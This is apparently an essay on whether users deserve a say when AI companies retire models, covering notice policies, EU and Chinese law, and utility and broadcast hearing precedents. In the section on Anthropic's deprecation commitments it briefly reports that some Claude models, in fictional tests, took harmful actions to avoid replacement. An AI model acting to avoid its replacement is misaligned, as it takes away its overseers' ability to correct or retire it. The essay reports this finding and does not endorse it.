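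When a company has encouraged people to rely on a model, that supports a duty to withdraw it carefully more directly than it supports a right to be heard. The company could meet that duty with a long notice period and good export tools. The argument for a hearing also depends on the claim that the company cannot find out how people rely on the model without asking them. That claim is plausible for a general chatbot, which people use for purposes its maker never planned, but less so for a companion app, whose maker knows it is selling companionship.

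### Who is affected, including people who never used the model

Democratic theorists often hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that nobody can list those people before the decision, because who is affected depends on which option wins and even on which options are on the agenda. The safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Goodin accepted this implication. Where it was impractical, he suggested limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

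Goodin was writing about who should vote in a democracy, where extra voters make each vote count for less. The problem is milder for hearings, because a tribunal can let an association speak for its members and require them to show a serious and specific stake.

Nozick objected to the affected-interests principle by pointing out that if four men propose to one woman, her choice may affect all of them deeply, yet none of them has a vote on it. Many critics of the principle prefer a narrower rule, under which people have a claim to a say only if a decision binds them, as a law binds citizens. OpenAI's decisions do not bind its users this way, because users can stop using ChatGPT. Under this rule, they have no claim to a say unless leaving is so hard that they are effectively stuck.

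If being affected gives people a claim to be heard, some people besides users have that claim too. A scientist who has never used Codex may need it to check a colleague's paper. People waiting for a faster new model have an interest in freeing the computing power that an old one uses. Others have reason to want a model removed or changed. Sewell Setzer III, a teenager in Florida, died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company, which agreed in January 2026 to settle. She has a greater stake in how such chatbots work than most of their users do.

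A hearing open only to current users would be biased towards keeping the model, because many of the people it served badly will have left. The affected-interests principle therefore supports a wider hearing than the GPT-4o campaigners would probably want. It gives no particular reason to expect such a hearing to save a model.

### When leaving is costly

Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice offers a more practical argument. When customers leave, a company learns that something is wrong and has a reason to fix it. When leaving is hard, the company has to learn from complaints instead. Wu applies this to AI models and adds that large organisations can often protect themselves by contract, while individuals and small firms usually cannot. So the people who find it hardest to leave may also have the least bargaining power.

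How much users lose by leaving is hard to judge, because many manage to take something with them. Most of Banks's respondents tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found ChatGPT users who did the same after model updates disrupted a companion's behaviour, or who tried to steer the new model with written instructions.

Whether moving a companion to another platform works depends partly on how the user thinks about the companion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who see the companion as separate from the platform that runs it. These users can at least imagine a move, but Lai found that many GPT-4o users could not.

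New national rules on humanlike AI services took effect in China in July 2026, and several large providers restricted or withdrew the companions that users had created. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 posts about this on the social network RedNote, with some 3,400 comments and replies. Users saved their conversations and moved to other services or to models on their own computers, though not everyone had the equipment and skill to run a model themselves. The saved conversations did not necessarily bring back shared memories or the familiar way of talking. Users who moved to another Chinese provider were still subject to the same rules.

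If the problem is that leaving is too hard, companies may do better to make it easier than to give users a hearing. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations when it turned to business customers. When the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, ran out of money, it released OpenMoxie, which was meant to keep the robot's basic functions working. Such measures probably deal with most of the problem for prompts and business data. Researchers can avoid the problem by using a model whose weights they can download, if a suitable one exists. Hirschman's argument is strongest for users who value the model itself, because they can export their data but not the model.

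### Does a fair hearing make the result easier to accept?

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) reports that their view of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure had been fair than on whether they had got what they wanted. A chance to state their case was an important part of fairness. If the same holds for AI users, a hearing could be worth having even if the model is still retired.

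Surveys like this leave some doubt about cause and effect, because people who already trust the authorities may judge their procedures more kindly. Experiments help resolve that doubt, but they also expose a weakness in the argument. In 1990 Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students do a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who couldn't speak did.

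A company could therefore calm its users with a hearing it had no intention of acting on. Robert MacCoun, in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), called procedural fairness a double-edged sword for this reason. The calming effect gives companies a motive for holding hearings but does not show that users are entitled to them. It may also fade if users notice that their evidence never makes a difference. Standing offers some protection because it includes the right to seek review, which makes a sham hearing riskier for the company.

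Nobody seems to have tested whether a hearing would help users who lose an AI model. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Kim and others, cited by Do and colleagues, in which a warning before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced users' sense of loss, particularly among the more attached. Reasons may matter too. The Chinese users compared the text of the new rules with what each company said, and with rival services that were still running, to work out whether their provider had really been forced to withdraw. Some disputed the comparison with rivals because the services had different functions and safeguards. A hearing could have settled some of this by making the companies explain themselves.

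### Is a refund enough?

The view that a subscription buys a service and not a particular model counts against all four arguments. Customers know that AI products change quickly, and most want the improvements. Keeping old models running takes computing power that other customers would rather see used for new ones. On this view, a user who dislikes a change should get a refund for any unused time and go to a competitor. Companies can also write the terms to suit themselves, and Newman and Sawicki (2026) argue in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that this lets them settle or sidestep many legal questions about AI, although consumer law sets some limits on changes to a service.

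*Deprecation as dispossession*, a 2026 paper by Luo and Chen Ying Claude, takes nearly the opposite position. According to Wu's summary, it treats the end of a model as a dispossession that can disrupt relationships and patterns of use, and argues that existing law and ethics do not deal adequately with the loss. "Dispossession" is a strong word, since users never owned the weights and can often keep what they contributed, such as prompts and conversations. They lose what they had made by combining these with the company's model. That is hard to call property, but it explains why a refund for the company's part can leave a user much worse off than before.

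Refunds matter to many people. After Replika's change, posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that used mental-health terms. Someone who had paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription had an obvious reason to ask for one. But a refund cannot exceed what the user paid, and the researchers who relied on Codex had paid nothing.

Competition protects some users better than others. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, Willison (2023) called OpenAI's three days' notice of the shutdown a major strategic misstep, because it shook developers' confidence just as rivals and open-source alternatives were improving. Developers can take their next project elsewhere, so a company has reason to keep their trust. A small group of users attached to one model can only cancel their own subscriptions, and they can't get that model from a competitor.

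Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepts in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that retiring a model has costs even when its successor is clearly better. For most users the service view still seems right, provided they get decent notice and their money back. It is weakest where a company has encouraged people to depend on a model that no rival can replace. Those users have a reasonable claim to be heard, mainly because they may know of a less damaging way to make the change.

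The Italian regulator's order to Replika was about protecting minors, but the company took erotic role-play away from paying adults all over the world. Seven weeks later, it gave the feature back to users who had joined before February. Users might have proposed that exception at the start if the company had been able to consult them within the 20 days the regulator gave it to comply.

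## What do AI companies and the law already promise users?

AI companies promise some users a minimum amount of notice before retiring a model, and developers usually get much more notice than people who use an app. The European Union and China have also passed laws that give users a few rights when a service changes or ends. Hardly any of these promises and laws let users influence the decision to retire a model, and OpenAI recently gave some developers half the notice it had promised.

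### How much notice companies give

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, meaning one it considers ready for ordinary commercial use. The minimum is three months for image generators and for specialised variants, such as models adapted for programming. Preview models, which OpenAI releases for early testing, may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it.

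ChatGPT users have no fixed minimum notice period before a model is removed. They had 15 days' warning before GPT-4o left the app in February 2026, and more recently about four weeks. Jin (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT on 14 October. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-5.6 Sol.

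In November 2026 OpenAI also said that it would generally retire ChatGPT models two generations behind the newest. This helps users guess when OpenAI will retire a model, but only if they know what it counts as a generation. OpenAI's API already offered GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 by then, so if each version number counts as a generation, GPT-5.6 was three generations behind GPT-6.2.

Developers can often keep using a model long after ChatGPT users have lost it. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but is due to keep it in the API until 1 April 2027. There is good reason to give developers more time, because they have software to rewrite and test. But the extra time reflects the work of moving to a new model, not how much a ChatGPT user might lose.

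When a model becomes generally available, Microsoft sets its retirement date, normally for 18 months later. After 12 months it stops accepting new customers for the model, and at least 60 days before retirement it notifies those still using it. It chooses the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a better one may appear. If customers complain that Microsoft let them come to rely on the model, Microsoft can answer that they knew the end date from the start, like the borrowers of the bus in Nozick's example.

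Anthropic has promised developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, though it gave six months' notice for Claude Opus 3. Google Cloud's general terms have promised 12 months' notice before Google discontinues a service, unless it substitutes a materially similar one. A newer version of Gemini, Google's model, might well count as a substitute, in which case Google would not owe users of the old version that notice. A company can also drive users away from a model without retiring it, for example by raising its price. Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in price in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

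Many people use a model through another company's product, and that company sets its own notice period. On 7 May, GitHub told users of its programming assistant Copilot that they would lose GPT-4.1 on 1 June, 25 days later (*Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1*, 2026). OpenAI had not yet set a date for withdrawing the model from its API. GitHub invited feedback in the announcement, but it had already fixed the date.

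### Three months instead of six

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their smaller "mini" variants, from the API on 14 January 2027. By OpenAI's own policy, developers should have had six months, because these were not preview models and do not resemble OpenAI's examples of specialised variants, which are models for chat, programming and in-depth research. OpenAI's *Deprecations* already contained the six-month promise in August.

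OpenAI's other notices from 2026 make this one look more like an exception than a habit.

| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Minimum under the policy | Actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months | 6 months |
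| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.5 cyber preview | 5 November 2026 | 1 February 2027 | About 2 weeks | Almost 3 months |
| GPT-4o, later versions, and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |

A few speech models also got only about three months' notice, though OpenAI might class those as specialised. Otherwise OpenAI gave at least its minimum notice, and sometimes twice that. The oldest version of GPT-4o got the full six months, but a developer who moved to a later version would have to move again within three months of the first shutdown.

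Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no reason in its notice for the shorter period, such as safety or compliance. In April, the company had said it was retiring an earlier batch of models to improve reliability and simplify the choice between models, according to an email that a developer copied to OpenAI's forum under the title *Deprecation notice*.

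A user on OpenAI's community forum wrote in a thread title that the January shutdown was coming "without required notice". The thread had about 200 views and no replies by mid-November. In another thread, which had eight replies, a user asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until a genuine replacement for its behaviour existed. Neither thread seems to have had any effect, and Digital Matters still listed 14 January as the deadline in early December.

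The missing months matter most to customers who fine-tuned these models. OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in May 2026. From 6 January 2027, eight days before the shutdown, even existing customers will be unable to train new models. In a discussion titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would go to waste. Someone replied that GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date yet and predicted that OpenAI would give six months' notice of any shutdown. A customer who planned around that prediction would now have half that time, and no OpenAI model on which to repeat the training.

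Switching is easier for other customers, but it still takes some work. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. It costs less per token (the short piece of text by which companies charge), but it reasons before answering unless the developer turns this off. According to Digital Matters, the extra reasoning can raise costs, slow answers and break older plug-ins. Small websites may rely on a plug-in that somebody set up in 2024 and forgot, and the last weeks before the deadline fall over Christmas and New Year.

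A developer probably could not force OpenAI to keep its six-month promise. They would have to show that the promise was part of their contract or, in an American court, that they reasonably relied on it and that it would be unjust not to enforce it. Even if they won, they might recover only the cost of a hurried migration, which for most customers would be less than the cost of suing.

OpenAI can also change the policy. In August, it promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" if a safety or compliance problem forced an early retirement. By November, it had removed that sentence and added image generators to the three-month group. On 10 November, it gave users of one image generator three months' notice, whereas in June it had given users of its older image models six months. Developers had no formal part in any of these changes.

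A right of review could help here even if users had no say over whether to retire a model. A reviewer would only have to compare two dates with a published minimum and ask OpenAI whether an exception applied. That is much simpler than judging whether GPT-6 Luna is a good substitute for GPT-4o.

### Anthropic interviews its models

In its November 2025 commitments on deprecation, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, but does not promise to act on them.

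Anthropic gives two reasons for considering the models themselves when it retires them. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object, and the company hopes that a less threatening retirement process will make such behaviour less likely. It also thinks that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though it calls this the most speculative of its concerns. It says that retiring models also has disadvantages for users and researchers.

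Anthropic first tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement, but included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more support to users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview procedure and published a page of advice for users changing models.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it explained that paying subscribers could keep using the model in its app and that developers could apply for API access. Opus 3 had asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved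 it, and made no commitment to treat later models the same way.

Neither document describes a formal effort to ask users what they want. Anthropic clearly knew that people liked Opus 3, and it may have learned a good deal from them informally. But it interviews the model, keeps a written record and has said it will consider the model's low-cost requests, while it gives users a support page. Anthropic did act on a request from the model for better treatment of users.

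The interview is a limited form of participation for models or anyone else. Anthropic holds it after deciding to retire the model, so it can affect the retirement arrangements but is unlikely to affect the decision. Anthropic cautions that the model's answers can depend on the context of the interview and on how much the model trusts the company. Users' answers would be biased too, but users can describe what they do with a model outside the conversations Anthropic sees.

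Anthropic's promise to keep the weights may matter more to users than the interviews, even though it gives them no access. Once a company has deleted a model, a successful complaint could lead to a refund or an apology but could not bring the model back. If the company has kept the weights, a review could still lead to the model's return. As a fallback, the GPT-4o campaigners have asked OpenAI for a similar promise.

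### What it costs to keep an old model

Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow "roughly linearly" with their number. For a model to answer quickly, its weights have to be held in the memory of expensive chips, so a model with a thousand users occupies some machines even when none of those users is typing. Engineers also have to keep each model working as the surrounding software changes. Keeping ten models available therefore costs about ten times as much as keeping one, plus the cost of answering users' messages.

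This is a good argument against keeping every model forever. A company that released six models a year and retired none would have 30 to run after five years, and would save little by running so many. But the argument does not show that keeping one particular model is expensive, because that depends on the size of *F*, and Anthropic gives no figure. Its treatment of Opus 3 shows that it could afford at least one exception.

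The number of remaining users also matters. Suppose keeping a model available costs $1 million a month (an invented figure). If 100,000 subscribers still use it, covering the cost would take $10 a month from each, which some might agree to pay. If only 1,000 remain, each share rises to $1,000 a month, which hardly anyone would pay.

The company does not save the whole cost of the old model by retiring it, either, because most of its users will move to a newer model, and the company has to pay for those answers too. It saves *F*, and more if the newer model is cheaper to run. GPT-6 Luna may be an example, since OpenAI charges less per token for it than for the four models it replaces, although prices are only a rough guide to costs. A company short of chips has another reason to retire the old model, because it can then use the old model's chips to serve more customers.

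Companies can reduce the cost of an old model by running it on fewer machines, which makes users wait longer for answers, or they can charge for it. OpenAI already does something like the latter for developers who buy dedicated capacity. At present, users have to take the company's word that the cost is too high. At a hearing, they could reasonably ask for the value of *F* and say what price or delay they would accept.

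### The right to leave in European law

EU law limits how a company can change a digital service that consumers use. Under Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, adopted in 2019, a company may change an ongoing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to the required standard only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason. The company must also explain the change clearly and make it at no extra cost to the consumer.

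If the change makes the service worse for consumers in more than a minor way, the company must also tell them reasonably in advance what will change and when, in a form they can keep, such as an email. They can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving this information or of the change itself, whichever is later.

Suppose a subscriber in France pays for ChatGPT mainly to use one model, and OpenAI replaces it. OpenAI would need a valid reason in the contract, but under the directive's preamble that reason could be as broad as adapting to new technology or other important operational needs. The subscriber would have to show more than minor harm, judged objectively by the purpose of the service and the features normal for services of its type. A sharp fall in translation quality might meet that test, but a change in the model's personality would be harder to judge, because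 a court might ask what an ordinary chatbot user expects rather than how much this subscriber grieved.

A subscriber who won could cancel and get back any money paid in advance for the rest of the subscription. With some exceptions, they could also ask for the content they had created on the service. They could not demand the old model back or require OpenAI to listen to them before the change.

Article 19 gives companies some reason to keep the old version available. Consumers lose the right to leave if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and that service still meets the required standard. Legacy access could satisfy this rule for people who were already paying, but not for free users who had to buy a subscription to get the old model, as they did when GPT-4o returned in August 2025. The directive can cover free services when users provide personal data, but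 the right to cancel a free account is of little use.

The directive also leaves out most developers, because it covers only consumers unless a country has extended the rules to small businesses. It deals with changes to a service, so it may not cover a companion app that closes altogether. In that case, a separate EU directive on unfair contract terms may help, because courts can treat a term as unfair if it lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice or serious grounds.

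EU countries must allow at least one kind of outside body, such as a public authority or a consumer organisation, to enforce the Digital Content Directive through a court or regulator. Where national law gives this power to consumer organisations, users have something close to collective standing. But a court would ask whether the company had met the legal conditions, and a company that had could retire a model most of its users wanted to keep.

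### China's rules on companions

China has more specific rules for AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures that five government bodies issued in April and that took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research, so they do not protect a person who loses a favourite writing tool. They probably do not apply to companies based abroad.

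A Chinese provider that ends a service entirely must tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, publish a notice promptly. Latham & Watkins mention no minimum period. Soulmate's users had about a week before the app closed, and that much notice might be enough to satisfy the Chinese rule. Users also have a right to copy their chat histories, which they could take to another service.

The measures make providers responsible for safety when they launch, upgrade or end a service. If new technology changes a service significantly, the provider must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. The assessment has to cover training data, emergency procedures, protections for children and old people, and how complaints are handled. American and European users get nothing this close to a regulator's review when a company replaces a model. But the review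 is about safety, and Latham & Watkins describe no role in it for users who want to keep the old version.

The provider must set up a complaints procedure with stated deadlines and reply to users who complain. However, it judges complaints about its own conduct, and the law firm's account mentions no requirement to wait for complaints before making a change. ChatGPT users have no similar right to an answer when they ask why a model is being retired.

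The penalties are fairly small for a large company. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum doubles if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service. This is a much greater threat to the company than a fine, but it is a poor remedy for users who complained because they wanted the service to continue.

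The public could comment on the measures from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. For users of the companions that Chinese providers later withdrew, this may have been the best chance to affect what happened, but they would have had to foresee how companies would react to draft rules.

### California and New York

The first American laws on companion chatbots, California's SB 243 and New York's S-3008C, date from 2025. Both require companies to make clear that users are talking to an AI and to have procedures for dealing with signs of suicide or self-harm. California adds protections for children, including reminders to take a break. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists the duties in detail, and none concerns what a company owes users when it changes or closes a companion.

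California also lets people who suffer injury from a violation of this law sue for a court order and at least $1,000 in damages. Someone who has lost a companion can sue only if the company breached one of the law's duties. A company that disclosed its chatbot was an AI, followed its self-harm procedures and then closed the service overnight would not have broken this law by closing it.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. Audits could have given someone outside the company information about how a service was changing, and users would need that information to contest a replacement.

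### How much of a say users have

On the six levels of participation, from notice up to a veto, these rules mostly stop at the first or second.

| Rule or practice | Highest level for users |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API policy | Notice |
| OpenAI's practice in ChatGPT | Notice, sometimes with published reasons |
| Microsoft's schedule | Notice, from the model's launch |
| Anthropic's commitments | Notice and general reasons; the model itself can comment |
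| EU Digital Content Directive | Notice and a reason stated in the contract |
| China's measures on companions | Notice when a service ends, and a reply to complaints |
| California and New York laws | None of the six when a companion ends |

The European right to leave isn't on this scale because it is a remedy. The Chinese right to complain is closest to a chance to comment, but a complaint may come after the decision.

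OpenAI has sometimes sounded willing to ask developers before retiring a model. When it released o4-mini in April 2025, it thought the new model was much better than the older o3-mini. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said the company would still wait for developers' feedback before deprecating o3-mini, because its own tests "only tell part of the story" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said retirement might make sense later if most developers switched happily. A year later, OpenAI announced o3-mini's shutdown with six months' notice.

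This was a sensible way to treat developers, but Sanders was only stating an intention, so developers had no right to an answer. His test also depended on what most developers did. A developer whose product worked only with o3-mini could have reported the problem and still lost the model because everyone else had moved on.

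## How did utility customers and radio listeners win a hearing?

OpenAI could decide for itself whether to wait for developers' views before retiring o3-mini. An American electricity company that wants to raise its prices usually has to ask a state commission, and its customers can join the case and argue against the increase. Telephone customers can object when a carrier wants to end a service. Between 1970 and 1981, radio listeners could sometimes get a hearing before a station dropped the music they liked. The listeners eventually lost that dispute, which is the closest of these to the argument over GPT-4o.

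Electricity customers won a hearing most easily. In 1945 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that reviews many agency decisions, held that a consumer of electricity could appeal an order setting the rates. In 1961 it let a public transit rider appeal a fare increase. Both rulings later helped television viewers win *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), in which the same court noted that even a small loss to each customer had been enough to allow an appeal.

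### A rate case, step by step

Most households can get electricity over only one company's wires, so they can't switch if it charges too much. When a company wants to raise its rates, it files the new rates with the commission that regulates it, along with its accounts and written testimony from its experts. The commission normally suspends the new rates while it investigates, so customers continue to pay the old ones. The federal commission, which oversees wholesale rates, can suspend new rates for up to five months, and many state commissions can suspend them for longer.

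Consumer groups, cities and large industrial customers can then ask to intervene. Once admitted, they can send the company written questions and demand documents, a stage called discovery. Discovery may help them most, because the company holds nearly all the relevant figures. Each side's experts file written testimony and respond to the other side's. Lawyers then cross-examine the experts at a hearing, unless the parties have already settled.

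The commission must base its order on this evidence and explain its reasons in writing. A losing party can ask for a rehearing and then appeal to a court. The court checks whether the commission followed the law and had evidence for its findings, but it does not normally set the rate itself.

Much of the argument is about the numbers in one formula:

*R* = *O* + *D* + *T* + (*r* × *B*)

*R* is the revenue the company may collect in a year. *O* is operating costs such as fuel and wages, *D* is depreciation (the year's share of the cost of equipment that wears out) and *T* is taxes. *B* is the asset base, roughly what the company has invested in plant and wires minus past depreciation. *r* is the percentage return the commission allows on *B* to pay lenders and shareholders.

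Say the company has operating costs of $60 million, depreciation of $15 million and taxes of $10 million. It has an asset base of $200 million and asks for a return of 8 percent, which is $16 million. *R* is then $101 million, or $1,010 a year for the average customer. A consumer group intervenes, and its expert shows that similar companies attract investors with a return of 7 percent. If the commission agrees, the return falls to $14 million and the average bill to $990. (In practice the company's income tax would probably fall too.)

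The group has saved customers $2 million a year, which is only $20 each. No household would pay an expert $100,000 to save $20, so customers need someone to represent all of them.

### Who pays for the customers' side

Most states have a public consumer advocate, an office with its own lawyers and experts that argues for customers in utility cases. California's Public Advocates Office must by law seek the lowest rates consistent with safe and reliable service. Such an office can take part in case after case and get to know a company's accounts. But the customers it represents disagree with one another, for instance about how to divide costs between households and factories. This problem would be worse for a public advocate for AI users, because some users would want an old model kept and others would want its computing power used for a new one.

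California also compensates private groups that intervene. A group has to show that taking part without compensation would cause it significant financial hardship, and after the decision it submits a claim for its time and costs. The commission grants an award only for a "substantial contribution", meaning that it adopted at least part of the group's factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from customers. In the invented case, an award of $150,000 would cost each customer $1.50 once, compared with a saving of $20 a year.

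Because the group is paid afterwards, if at all, it has a reason not to waste the commission's time. But the delay favours established organisations that can afford to wait. A newly formed group of chatbot users might struggle to finance even one case this way.

It is hard to know how much intervenors lower bills. Commissions often grant less than a company requested, but a company that expects a cut can ask for more. California's awards are somewhat better evidence, since the commission has to identify what the group contributed, but they can't show whether the commission's own staff would have reached the same conclusion without the group.

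Rate cases are also slow. New York's take about 11 months. In California, Pacific Gas and Electric applied in June 2021 for rates meant to start in January 2023, and the commission decided the case in November 2023. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT after less than six months. An 11-month case begun on the day the model appeared would be only about half finished when the model was removed.

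### Permission to end a telephone service

A faster process applies when a telephone company wants to stop providing a service. Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it can discontinue, reduce or impair a telecommunications service. The carrier must notify its customers by the day it applies, and tell them about replacement services and how to object. If it is replacing an old technology with a new one, it must also describe the affected customers and any difference in price, and an officer or other authorised representative must certify that the information is true.

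Approval is usually automatic. After the FCC publishes notice of the application, customers and others typically have 15 days to object, and the carrier receives approval on the 31st day unless the FCC intervenes. Staff normally approve an application unless customers would lack a reasonable substitute or the public would be harmed in some other way. The number of remaining customers doesn't decide the outcome, whereas the number of remaining users nearly did for GPT-4o.

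The FCC has been making it easier to end old services. *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), an order the FCC adopted in March, replaced two complicated tests of whether a substitute was good enough with one list of acceptable kinds of substitute. Carriers had used one of the old tests only eight times in nearly seven years. The order also applied the 31-day limit to dominant carriers, whose applications had taken 60 days. When the FCC published the order in April, it postponed several parts, including this change, to a date it would announce later.

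Carriers can now also stop selling certain old services to new customers without applying for FCC approval, as long as they keep serving existing ones. This is the telephone industry's version of legacy access. FCC staff had already allowed it temporarily, and in 2025 the FCC proposed making it permanent. The change gives carriers a reason to phase out a service gradually, because they need approval only to cut off the remaining customers.

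The telephone companies' trade association asked the FCC to drop the approval requirement wherever a carrier attested that alternatives existed and that it had told its customers. The FCC refused, because without customers' objections it could not confirm that a replacement was available. NTCA, which represents rural carriers, had argued that the coverage on official maps bore little resemblance to what people experienced. An AI company's own tests of a new model can similarly fail to match what users experience.

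Regulators do not always protect customers who object, though. The alarm industry told the FCC that about five million installed alarm panels still relied on an older signaling method, and asked it to require replacement services to support them. The FCC declined, partly because it had warned the industry in its rules years earlier that compatibility requirements would end in 2025.

Objections also rarely stop a service from ending. By the FCC's count, dominant carriers have filed about 12 applications a year since 2013, and only about a tenth of them drew objections. The FCC took three off the automatic track and later approved them. Objections may be rare because nearly all customers had good alternatives, or because 15 days is too short for people to find out whether they do, as some groups argued to the FCC.

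Objectors to a recent Verizon application at least got a longer review. In August 2026 the company asked to end its old copper telephone service in nine states. The network could serve 12 million locations but had only 277,000 subscribers, about 2 percent (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Needs More Time to Look at Verizon Copper Retirement*). Local governments, subscribers and others had raised concerns, including about whether replacements would be available. On 25 September, the day before approval would have become automatic, the FCC took the application off the automatic track but said this was not a final decision on the merits (Hearn, 2026, *FCC Hits Pause on Verizon’s Copper Retirement Plan*). It approved the request two months later (Neenan, 2026, *After Extended Review, FCC Approves Verizon Copper Retirement in Nine States*).

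Customers' influence also depends on which regulator has final authority. In June the FCC let AT&T end copper voice service at more than 184,000 locations in California, and the state's utility commission appealed to the FCC's own commissioners. Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules* that by the end of October the FCC was circulating an order to override California's rules on retiring copper, as AT&T had requested. If a state gave AI users a hearing, the federal government could take it away in the same way.

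### Viewers challenge a television licence

The FCC also licenses radio and television stations, and until 1966 it did not let their audiences contest a licence as parties. That changed because of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. Viewers had complained about the station since 1955, when it allegedly cut off a network programme featuring a lawyer from the civil rights organisation NAACP and displayed the words "Sorry, Cable Trouble". When WLBT applied to renew its licence in 1964, a church organisation, a local congregation and two civil rights leaders asked to intervene. They had monitored a typical week of programmes and alleged that the station gave Black people, who made up almost 45 percent of the population in its main service area, much less airtime than others.

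The FCC refused to admit them because they had suffered no greater injury than the general public. It also feared that letting audiences in would overwhelm it with a "host of parties". It held no hearing, but it took the complaints seriously enough to renew the licence for one year instead of the usual three, on condition that the station improve.

Judge Warren Burger, writing for the D.C. Circuit, found the FCC's rule hard to defend. It allowed an electronics manufacturer to contest a licence because the station's owner also sold appliances, but it excluded the station's viewers. If viewers could not object effectively, perhaps nobody would. The FCC admitted that it could not monitor thousands of broadcasters itself, and rival stations might keep quiet because they liked having a weak competitor or hoped for the same favour at their own renewal.

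Burger replied to the fear of a flood of objectors that the FCC could control who took part. It could choose a few responsible groups with roots in the community, make them combine their petitions and reject obstructive ones. The expense of taking part would deter many others. The court ordered the FCC to hold a hearing and admit at least one of the objectors, and it stressed that they would be there to defend the public interest, not a private one. That condition would be awkward for people who want a favourite chatbot back. They would have to argue that keeping it served users more widely, or rely on a statute that protected their own interests.

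The FCC held the hearing and renewed the licence again. The objectors appealed a second time, and in *Office of Commun. of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969) the D.C. Circuit threw out the renewal and told the FCC to invite other applicants. The right to a hearing would have gained the objectors little if they could not also have appealed the decision.

### Listeners try to save a classical station

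WLBT's critics accused it of breaking its legal duties. Listeners to WEFM in Chicago just wanted to keep something they liked, which made their complaint much more like that of GPT-4o's users. WEFM had played classical music since 1940. In 1972 its owner, Zenith, agreed to sell it for $1 million to a company that planned to play rock. Zenith announced the sale on air and in a newspaper but didn't mention the change of music, which the rules didn't require it to disclose. More than 1,000 listeners still wrote to the FCC in protest.

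The FCC approved the sale of WEFM without a hearing, reasoning that Chicago had two other classical stations and that competition would produce the best mix of music. The full D.C. Circuit set that decision aside in *Citizens Committee to Save Wefm* (1974). One of those stations did not reach WEFM's whole service area. The other had described itself as a "fine arts" station, and the FCC had not established that it was a reasonable substitute.

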